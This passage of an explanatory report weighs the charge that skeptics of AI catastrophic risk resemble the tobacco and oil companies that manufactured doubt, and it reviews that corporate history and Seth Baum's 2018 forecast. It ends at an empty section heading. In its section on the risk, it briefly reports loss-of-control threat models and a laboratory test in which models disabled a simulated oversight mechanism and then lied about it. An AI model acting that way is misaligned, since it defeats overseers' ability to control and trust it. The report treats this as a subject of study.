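# The merchants-of-doubt comparison and skeptics of AI catastrophic risk

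## What is being claimed, and about whom

The merchants-of-doubt comparison likens people who publicly doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe to the industry-funded scientists who once cast doubt on the harms of tobacco and oil. The phrase comes from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Some advocates of AI safety now apply it to skeptics with ties to the companies that develop the most capable AI models, or to those companies' investors.

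The accusation is often only a few words in a social media post. On 29 October 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, posted a message to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Tegmark asked for "arguments rather than acronyms" and thanked the politicians Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for seeing that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for the risk. LeCun replied the same day, in a post that DailyAI quotes alongside Tegmark's. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all warned of the danger, were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". He said they wanted regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, and that Tegmark was "giving ammunition" to people who hoped to ban open AI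 research.

Each man accused the other's side of serving companies. Tegmark's complaint about missing arguments was not quite fair. The two had faced each other in June 2023 in the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun's position there was that people would keep AI under control. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* reports that LeCun's October post also argued for building "guardrails" and "objectives" into AI systems to make them controllable.

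### The risk

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People on all sides use the term loosely. Swoboda, Uuk (of the Future of Life Institute) and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist worried about the risk, treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near-synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thinks the worry is a distraction, uses such words just as loosely. This matters because an engineered virus could kill millions without threatening the species, and a person may reasonably fear such a pandemic and still think extinction far-fetched.

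Researchers who take the risk seriously usually have one of two routes in mind. One is accident or misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers turned a system for designing medicines into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is loss of control. It is difficult to state exactly what people want a machine to do, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gathers resources. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and one that far exceeded people at planning and persuasion might succeed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that outcome would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave the system the opportunity. In one laboratory test it reviews, models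 told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report, published in February 2026, concluded that no system yet had the required level of capability and that experts differ greatly on how likely such a loss of control is. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

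### Four things to doubt

A skeptic is someone who publicly doubts that catastrophic risk from AI is real, large, near or a good basis for policy. The label covers people who disagree with one another. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a common reaction to the warnings is that the dangers are "too improbable or too far in the future" to deserve concern, but a person can hold either of these doubts without the other. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort people by degree of doubt, calling someone who dismisses the danger altogether a denialist and keeping "skeptic" for someone who accepts some risk but questions its extent. When weighing an accusation, it helps more to know exactly what a person doubts than how strongly they doubt it.

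Very capable AI may not be possible, at least by any route now known. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that researchers have neglected the hard work on general intelligence in favour of practical applications, so there is no clear path to it. His argument doesn't imply that such a machine would be harmless if somebody built it, or that governments should ignore the prospect.

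A person may instead doubt that the danger is near. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects people to see new risks coming long before they arrive. Yet in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he writes that catastrophic risk from AI and robots is worth worrying about, because these systems act directly on the physical world and a single flaw can compromise every system of the same type. He had signed that year's public statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, though he apparently regretted it somewhat afterwards.

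Doubting that very capable AI would be dangerous is another distinct position. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, supposes for the sake of argument that people develop a superintelligent system. She told *El País* in 2024 that she does not believe such a system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. Tangermann quotes LeCun making a similar argument, that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate".

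Finally, some people doubt that the danger justifies new rules now. The computer scientist Dawn Song is a co-author of *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, as are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe. Song also wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* with sixteen others. It says risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Co-authors do not always endorse every line, but Song and Bommasani clearly do not think the subject is science fiction.

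Most skeptics combine several doubts, which depend largely on predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on a popular technology podcast, and compared LeCun's with those of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. People can reasonably disagree about these questions without a hidden motive, but the study can't rule one out, because it covered only what people said, which Koçak and colleagues note may not match the private reasoning behind an opinion.

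### Interests and ties

A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or other, that could bias a person's judgment or statements, whether or not it does. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* explains that a conflict does not depend on any particular behaviour having occurred, so a person can have one even if everything they say is accurate. Institutions can have conflicts too. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on the lessons of tobacco, adds that the conflict lies between a company's interest in profit and the public's interest, whatever the company sells. On that reasoning, the concept applies to software companies as well as tobacco companies, but this does not settle whether the rest of the tobacco story applies.

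The usual ties work in different ways. A salary gives an employee a reason not to embarrass the employer, and that reason weakens when the job ends. LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of another AI company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*. Shares and share options tie a person's wealth to the company's value, and can outlast the job. In a rough ranking from medical ethics, *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* rates shareholding as a great risk, and large advisory board fees as riskier than small honoraria. A seat on a company's board brings duties to the company and usually money.

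Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued against adopting new AI rules until the added risks are better understood. A venture firm buys parts of many young companies and profits when their value rises, so a rule that raises costs across the industry can hurt much of what the firm owns.

Research grants are a more diffuse tie, because the money supports a laboratory and any pressure comes from wanting the next grant. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. A tie that most of the field shares does little to distinguish people who doubt the risk from people who fear it, so grants are weak evidence against skeptics in particular.

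One professor may also have several ties. The evidence-based policy article had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues discovered that five of them had company affiliations it did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Readers of a text about regulation had good reason to want those names. But one of the five, Gaël Varoquaux, was also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a company affiliation alone is a poor guide to which side a person is on.

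Pointing out a financial tie is different from using it to dismiss an argument. Psychologists call the latter source derogation, which means resisting a message by attacking the honesty, motives or competence of whoever delivers it. *Embodied Resistance to Persuasion in Advertising* lists it as a "contesting" strategy, along with arguing against the content. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, link contesting mainly to people's concern about being deceived. That concern is sometimes justified, and tobacco is the standard example, so the psychological label does not settle whether an attack on a source is fair. In his post, Tegmark asked for arguments but also hinted at who was paying.

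### Three strengths of the accusation

People who compare skeptics to merchants of doubt can mean at least three things by it, and each calls for different evidence.

The *mouthpiece charge* is the strongest form of the accusation. A mouthpiece is someone who says what a funder wants said, whatever the evidence. To support the charge an accuser would need to show something about the particular person, for instance that their public position changed when the money arrived, or that in private they believed the opposite. A salary or a block of shares shows only that a motive was available. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who have little patience with skeptics and classify their arguments by type of mistake, write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. (Their introduction does promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", which sits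 oddly with that restraint.)

The *amplification charge* is that someone funds or publicises people who already hold a convenient view, so that it looks more common than it is. This charge does not dispute the skeptic's sincerity. For illustration, suppose 100 researchers study a question and 20 of them doubt the danger. If everyone makes one public statement a year, the doubters account for 20 statements in 100. If a company then pays for each doubter to make six, they account for 120 in 200, and a listener who counts voices will think that most experts are doubters, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

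Evidence for this charge has to come from where money and attention go. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reviews earlier work arguing that AI companies do what tobacco and oil companies did, by funding academic research, sponsoring academic events and controlling the data and computing power that research needs. The study's own results are more mixed. Among public comments on US federal AI policy, those from universities, government bodies and civil society contained more citations of research and law. Companies do not appear to have flooded the record with studies, although citation counts don't show who paid for the cited research.

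The *delay charge* concerns an argument's effect, not its motive. On this view, a call for more evidence postpones regulation whether it comes from a lobbyist or an unpaid academic. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case. They cite Casado, the seventeen authors and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who wrote when vetoing an AI safety bill that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". They also print three unlabelled passages and ask readers to guess where each came from: testimony to Congress on smoking from 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill. The passages are hard to tell apart. But the exercise cannot show that the evidence was equally strong in all three cases, and asking for more evidence is sensible when there is little.

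Casper and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules that limit what developers may do with AI. But rules that govern how developers work, such as registering large models, reporting incidents or commissioning outside risk assessments, produce evidence, so they think a lack of it is a reason to adopt these rules sooner. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp. Bengio and colleagues, however, say that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work.

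The delay charge is narrower than the other two. It applies only to people who doubt that the danger justifies new rules now, and often to only part of what they propose. Larson can think that nobody knows how to build general intelligence and still not delay any law. LeCun wrote in November 2023 that regulating AI products was "fine" but that he opposed regulating research and development, so an accuser would have to say which kind of regulation he was delaying.

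## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is public uncertainty about a product's harms that an organised effort creates or increases to benefit those who profit from the product. The tobacco case is much better documented than the oil case because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to hand over their internal files. Much of this section's account of the early years comes from *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, the Harvard historian's sworn testimony for a federal lawsuit that went to trial in 2004. Brandt was an expert witness for the government, which was suing the companies, so he argues for one side. The judge disagreed with him on one important point, but he quotes the companies' files at length.

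### What researchers knew by 1953

Before 1950, the case against cigarettes rested largely on doctors' impressions. The surgeon Alton Ochsner saw that nearly all his lung cancer patients smoked, but so did many healthy people, and he had no comparison group. Two teams published proper comparisons in 1950. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who had doubted the link, gathered smoking histories from 684 lung cancer patients. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 650 patients with similar people without the disease, and kept the diagnosis from their interviewers so that the interviewers could not steer the answers. Both teams concluded that smoking was an important factor in lung cancer.

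By the end of 1953 there were at least five such studies. That December, Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice produced tumours in more than half of them. Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had already written in September that the association was strong enough to count as "proof within the everyday meaning of the word".

Some serious statisticians doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Joseph Berkson, head of statistics at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that studies of hospital patients can mislead, and found it suspicious that smoking seemed to raise the death rate from so many diseases. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

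Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered Fisher in 1959 with simple arithmetic. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden trait rather than smoking is the cause, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if the trait caused every case, the ratio between the two groups' cancer rates could be no larger than the ratio between their rates of the trait. Nobody had found a trait that differed nearly that much between smokers and non-smokers.

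Brandt dates the scientific consensus to the mid-1950s. Gladys Kessler (2006), the trial judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, dated it to 1964, when a committee appointed by the US surgeon general reviewed the research and named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men. If Kessler is right, the companies began their campaign in 1954, a decade before the question was settled, and a person could still have had honest doubts then. The case against the companies therefore depends heavily on what they knew and how they behaved.

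### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

On 14 December 1953, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of the major cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett stayed away. They had not met as a group since 1939, when a price-fixing conviction made such meetings legally dangerous. They came to hear John Hill, whose public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, would run their response.

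The executives wanted a committee for "public information" that would tell people the harm was unproven. Hill thought this would look self-interested. He advised them to pay for research, and the word "research" went into the committee's name. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, summarise his advice as supporting science rather than shunning it.

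The companies also agreed not to suggest that their own cigarettes were safer than their rivals'. For decades each brand had hinted that its rivals were harsher on the throat, and Old Gold had promised "not a cough in a carload". Such advertisements reminded smokers that cigarettes might be harmful.

Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote on 15 December that cancer research could be "only half an answer" and that the other half was public relations. He added that one of the hardest problems would be what to do with "significantly negative research results" if they turned up. Hartnett became the first chairman of the research committee.

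Hill & Knowlton's executives wrote "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which appeared in 448 newspapers in January 1954. In it, the tobacco companies said they accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration", believed their products were not injurious, and would fund research into every aspect of tobacco and health.

It is harder to say how much of this the companies knew to be false. Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published studies in February 1953 and cautiously concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, which outside researchers were already reporting. In 1956 another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, isolated a potent carcinogen from the smoke of Camel cigarettes, and by 1959 he had identified eight substances in smoke that caused cancer on mouse skin. Three scientists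 from British tobacco companies toured American laboratories in 1958, meeting company research directors and outside experts, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Rodgman told his employer that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". The case that the companies lied is therefore considerably stronger for their statements after 1958 than for the Frank Statement.

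### Research that avoided the question

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) funded real scientists, but its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill & Knowlton and had no scientific training. A committee of company lawyers watched over the work. Hoyt wrote in 1955 that the TIRC's major purposes were "Research and Public Relations" and that his job was to balance them.

The companies chose Clarence Cook Little, a biologist and former president of the University of Michigan, as scientific director. Little described himself as "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships" and was drawn to the idea that cancer came from a person's constitution, so the companies did not need to tell him what to think. Under his direction, most of the money went to research on genetics, environmental causes and the basic biology of cancer, and very little went to studying the effect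 of cigarette smoke on people.

Research of this kind can be sound, which makes it hard to object to. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* calls it "distracting" science and points out that peer review cannot catch it, because reviewers check whether a study is correct, not whether someone chose its topic to distract from another. The method was not entirely new. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, sugar companies had set up a research foundation in 1943 to support their position, and the TIRC hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

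The public relations work moved faster. The TIRC sent doctors and dentists a free periodical, *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. In 1959, Surgeon General Leroy Burney prepared an article naming smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill & Knowlton learned of its contents before it was published and had replies from Little and others ready for reporters. Newspapers then printed both Burney's conclusion and the replies, so readers saw two sides.

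The industry repeated Berkson's and Fisher's objections for years, and both men later became its paid consultants. Brandt accepts that some scientists were genuinely sceptical. He describes the original case of selective amplification, in which the industry found such scientists, gave them grants and platforms, and made a small group look like half of the profession.

### Lawyers, hidden money and a memo about doubt

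In 1958 the companies created the Tobacco Institute to handle lobbying and aggressive publicity. One of its lawyers explained that a second body would keep Little "untainted in his ivory tower", and that the legal staff liked the idea because they might want him as a witness. Fear of lawsuits shaped more and more of the research. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the government's 2010 brief to the Supreme Court by Katyal, West and colleagues, summarises the trial judge's findings on the later decades. Company lawyers directed some projects at the Council for Tobacco Research, the renamed TIRC, and ran others through "special accounts". They picked work likely to give favourable results. The companies then cited the findings as independent without mentioning who had paid for the research.

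Some later organizations had names that did not reveal their ties to the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies designed the Center for Indoor Air Research, which studied secondhand smoke, "to 'hide' industry involvement". Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco paid for it. The law firm Covington & Burling handled the bills so that payments could not be traced directly to a cigarette company.

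Privately, meanwhile, Philip Morris was receiving evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful. Ragnar Rylander, a professor of environmental medicine who received $150,000 a year from the company, discussed one set of rat experiments in a letter to its chief scientist. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* reports that in these experiments, sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning tip, damaged the rats' noses more severely than the smoke that a smoker draws in.

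The most famous sentence in the tobacco companies' files comes from a proposal for a publicity campaign that circulated at Brown & Williamson in 1969. "Doubt is our product," a marketing man wrote, "since it is the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. One memo is weak evidence about a whole industry, but people at two other companies described the same strategy. British American Tobacco later said the purpose of an international industry committee was to throw up "a smoke screen" and cast doubt on the research, and a senior Philip Morris executive explained that uncertainty gave smokers "a psychological crutch".

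Jean Boddewyn, a marketing professor in New York, was one academic who had hidden support from the tobacco industry. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published two editions of a report, edited by Boddewyn, that compared cigarette consumption in 16 countries and found no sign that advertising bans reduced it. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) revealed that Paul Bingham of British American Tobacco had written both editions. Neither edition disclosed Boddewyn's ties to the industry. Boddewyn presented the results to US House committees in 1986, 1987 and 1989, but he didn't disclose that tobacco money had paid for the study until 1989, in a footnote to his statement.

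Also in 1989, Boddewyn disclosed to readers of an addiction journal that he was "biased" because he had been a paid expert witness for the industry. The next year he agreed to testify in New Zealand for $10,000 plus travel. Philip Morris covered the cost, and the local tobacco institute planned to present him as the guest of a newspaper publishers' association. Even without knowing about his industry ties, a careful reader could have faulted the 16-country report for not accounting for prices or incomes. When the economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka accounted for both, in 22 countries, they found that complete advertising bans can reduce smoking.

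### The files and the judgment

Outsiders learned most of this decades later. Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but the client files stayed closed until 1989. In 1994 a researcher at the University of California received a large set of Brown & Williamson documents that a paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied, and the first studies of them came out in 1995. Lawsuits by US states then forced the release of millions more pages. The companies' 1998 settlement with the states also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*). Braun and colleagues write that companies still maintained in 1999 that the health hazards were unproven.

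The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law best known for its use against organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had acted together in a pattern of fraud. The case depended on showing that executives knew their statements were false or misleading, because being wrong about science is not fraud. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to deceive smokers about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, secondhand smoke and marketing to the young.

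The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) largely upheld Kessler's ruling but noted that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back safer cigarettes. An earlier appeal had also barred the courts from confiscating past profits. The companies had to publish corrective statements and stop describing cigarettes as "light", but the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the sanctions minor. Liggett had broken with the other companies by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and Kessler found that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy.

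When Philip Morris USA (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, it objected that the judgment punished old statements "that challenged the public-health community's consensus", which free-speech law would normally protect. The principle is a good one, because if disputing a consensus were fraud, Fisher would have been guilty of it. But the appeal court had already answered that the companies knew the statements were false when they made them. According to Katyal and colleagues, the companies' lawyer told that court that the companies were not challenging any of Kessler's findings of fact. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

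### What Exxon projected and what it said

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* shares Oreskes and Conway's view that tobacco companies supplied a playbook that other industries later used. Oil companies are the most cited example.

Exxon began briefing its managers on carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. In 1982, a primer by Marvin Glaser, an environmental manager there, circulated widely among executives with an instruction not to distribute it outside the company. The primer included a graph of projected warming over the following century.

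In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every global temperature projection they could find in the work of Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists between 1977 and 2003 and compared each with the temperatures later measured. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate. The lower figure comes from comparing temperatures date by date, and the higher one from also correcting for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. On average, the scientists projected 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, give or take 0.04.

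Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. They divided the error in the projected trend by the real trend and subtracted the result from one. For example, if the world warmed by 0.20 degrees per decade and a forecast predicted 0.25, the error is a quarter of the real change and the score is 75 per cent. A forecast of no warming scores zero. The company's projections averaged roughly 70 per cent, about as good as those of university and government scientists. Its researchers had also dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and estimated fairly well when human-caused warming would first become detectable.

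Exxon's leaders said something different in public. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In an earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Supran and Oreskes sorted 187 documents by the position they took. About 80 per cent of the internal documents and of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, 12 per cent acknowledged this and 81 per cent expressed doubt.

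ExxonMobil accuses Supran and Oreskes of choosing documents selectively. Their 2017 comparison also treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, although Mobil bought many of those opinion pieces before the two merged in 1999 and much of the early research was Exxon's. In a 2020 follow-up, they examined the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

The company's other defence is that its scientists published much of their work in ordinary journals. This is true, and it distinguishes Exxon from the tobacco companies. Exxon had no secret evidence that the planet was warming. University researchers knew the same things, and from 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the science, published them. But outsiders could not see that people inside the company accepted the science its executives were disputing.

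Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it fought limits on emissions until it disbanded in 2002. In 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". They also reviewed the climate contrarians' favourite arguments in the draft and found them unconvincing. The coalition removed that section before distributing the primer, as Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2009.

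No court has examined the oil companies' record the way Kessler examined the tobacco companies'. ExxonMobil won a fraud trial in New York in 2019, but that case concerned what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate rules.

### Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer

*Merchants of Doubt* is mainly about a few physicists who appear in one dispute after another. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, advised R.J. Reynolds from 1979 and helped it give away $45 million for medical research, much of it excellent and little of it about smoking. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, to defend President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. By 1989 the institute was publishing reports that blamed the sun for global warming. In 1996 Seitz wrote an article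 in the *Wall Street Journal* accusing the IPCC of corrupting its review process by altering a chapter of its report. The chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required.

Fred Singer, who had helped build the US weather satellite programme, disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. In 1994 he helped write a report, supported by Tobacco Institute money, that attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's finding that secondhand smoke causes cancer.

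Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and Singer acted from political conviction, and that funding explains too little of what they said. Both men had spent their careers on Cold War weapons and space programmes, and were fiercely anti-communist. As the Soviet threat faded, they came to see environmental regulation as the new way for the state to control people's lives. Oreskes and Conway call this outlook "free market fundamentalism". Their main evidence is that accepting the findings on smoke, acid rain, ozone or climate would in each case have strengthened the argument for government rules, although these sciences have little in common and neither man was a leading researcher in most of them. Singer stated his concern openly, and warned in the secondhand smoke report that there might be no limit to government control. The timing also supports Oreskes and Conway's explanation, since the Marshall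 Institute took up climate about a decade before ExxonMobil began giving it money.

This is still an inference about motive. Three of the four physicists at the centre of the book died before it appeared and could not respond. William Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors disputed an earlier version of the history in 2010, arguing that a 1983 climate report by a panel William chaired reflected most members' views, not his politics. Their objection concerns only Nierenberg, though, and the pattern is clearest for Singer and Seitz.

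If Oreskes and Conway are right, money does not explain why these men spoke, and they would probably have said much the same unpaid. Companies and sympathetic foundations gave them offices, publicity and an audience, which is what the amplification charge refers to.

### Five marks of manufactured doubt

Kessler applied a legal test for fraud, and Oreskes and Conway wrote a narrative history. Neither set out a checklist for other industries. The five marks below are this report's own reconstruction from the two cases, and others might divide them differently.

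| Mark | Tobacco | Oil | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong existing evidence | The studies of 1950–53; the surgeon general's report of 1964 | IPCC reports from 1990 | At the time |
| Private knowledge of it | The British scientists' trip report of 1958; Rodgman's assessment of 1962 | Glaser's primer of 1982; the Global Climate Coalition's draft of 1995 | Tobacco: mostly the 1990s. Oil: 2009 to 2015 |
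| An organised campaign | Hill & Knowlton's plans of December 1953; Hoyt's letter of 1955 | The American Petroleum Institute's draft plan of 1998 | Tobacco: after about 35 years. Oil: within weeks |
| Concealed funding | Records of the lawyers' special accounts; Bingham's letter about ghost-writing | Willie Soon's research contracts | Tobacco: the 1990s and after. Oil: 2015 |
| A message that does not change with the evidence | "Not proven" from 1954 to 1999 | Paid opinion pieces stressing uncertainty into the 2000s | At the time, to anyone who kept count |

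The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan that defined victory as ordinary citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science, and proposed recruiting scientists who were new to the public debate. The *New York Times* obtained the plan almost at once, so such campaigns do sometimes leak early. Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who attributes warming largely to the sun, received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests, which he did not disclose in many of his papers. Soon says the money never influenced his results. Concealment is nevertheless the weakest part of the case against the oil companies, because ExxonMobil listed many of its grants to think tanks in its published reports.

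What a company knew privately matters most, because it separates deceit from error, and Kessler's judgment depended on it. An unchanging message is poor evidence of deceit on its own. Brandt describes Berkson as unrelenting even after new studies had dealt with his criticisms, but Berkson may only have been stubborn. A charge of manufactured doubt also requires that strong evidence already existed, because without it a company that stresses uncertainty may be right, whatever its motives.

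The last column poses a problem for anyone judging a current industry. A journalist in 1960 could have read the cancer studies and noticed that the TIRC responded to every new one in the same way. The committee's name also showed who paid for it. But Rodgman's reports, Hoyt's letter and Hill's plans were all secret. If the journalist had insisted on seeing all five marks, the companies would have escaped blame for another thirty years. Assuming that the incriminating files must exist gives the right answer for tobacco, but it would also mean blaming any industry whose product somebody had called dangerous.

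In 1959, without access to the tobacco companies' internal files, Cornfield and his colleagues wrote that if the same findings had concerned a new product, with neither millions of addicted users nor a large industry "skilled in the arts of mass persuasion" behind it, people would generally have considered the danger beyond dispute. They could say this with some confidence because they had first examined the rival explanations for the rise in lung cancer, including Fisher's, and shown why each one failed.

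## How the comparison reached AI

The tobacco comparison entered the AI debate as a forecast. In 2018 Seth Baum, director of a small think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether people might one day use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) the way cigarette companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He concluded that hardly anyone was doing so yet.

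Baum separates intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of a subject, from politicized skepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else. He concedes that a single statement can serve both purposes. He worries most about politicized skepticism in defence of risky but profitable products, which he traces back to the tobacco disputes of the 1950s. The distinction is harder to apply than to define because it depends on the speaker's purpose. Two people can publish the same sentence doubting superintelligence, one to test an idea and the other to head off a law, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which purpose each had.

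In 2018 much of the argument took place in scholarly journals, and the skeptics were not buying advertisements or running other expensive campaigns. Most of them did not attack their opponents' character. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni included a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but apologised for it in a postscript.

Baum did see some hints of politics. Earlier AI researchers had made grand predictions that came to little, and the British Science Research Council slashed its support for AI after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973. Researchers who remembered such a slump had a reason to protect their field by talking down superintelligence, whether or not a company was paying them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who dismissed the danger, reminded some observers of climate skeptics because he too was a senior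 scholar speaking outside his field. Baum thought Pinker's reasoning was poor but said nobody had documented his motives. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had also expressed doubts about the danger. One commentator suggested that Zuckerberg wanted the public to think of software as "always friendly and tame", though Baum admits this may be conjecture.

Baum also cites a survey of 45 projects working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many fields. Only two dismissed concerns about the risk. He did not find this very reassuring, since Exxon's scientists had accepted the climate research that their company disputed in public.

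Baum thought that doubt about AI risk, if anyone did politicize it, might work even better than it had for tobacco or oil, and he gave four reasons. First, the people who know most about AI are largely the people who build it, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco are not the ones who study cancer. Second, doubt was already common among computer scientists who took no industry money, which made them more persuasive than paid doubters. Third, the uncertainty would last, because nobody can run ordinary safety tests on a machine that does not exist and whose existence might itself be the catastrophe. Climate projections, by contrast, start from physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory. Fourth, companies such as Facebook and Google had great influence over what the public reads.

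Two of these reasons also make the accusation harder to prove. If many computer scientists doubted the risk before anyone had a reason to pay them, their doubts can be explained without money. And if the uncertainty is real and lasting, there isn't the kind of strong evidence for the risk that made the tobacco companies' doubt dishonest. Baum described a situation where manufactured doubt would be effective and outsiders would struggle to tell it from ordinary doubt.

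He declined to say who was right about superintelligence, and wrote that the skeptics might be. Even if the danger were real, he wrote, government rules could make things worse, and politicized skepticism might then do some good by blocking them. But he thought the history suggested it would do harm. He advised honest skeptics to be careful where they spoke, because others might use their words as a political tool. This is the amplification charge, made as a forecast and without accusing anyone in particular. The AI industry's political spending since 2025 is a test of that forecast.

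### Yampolskiy on salaries and denial

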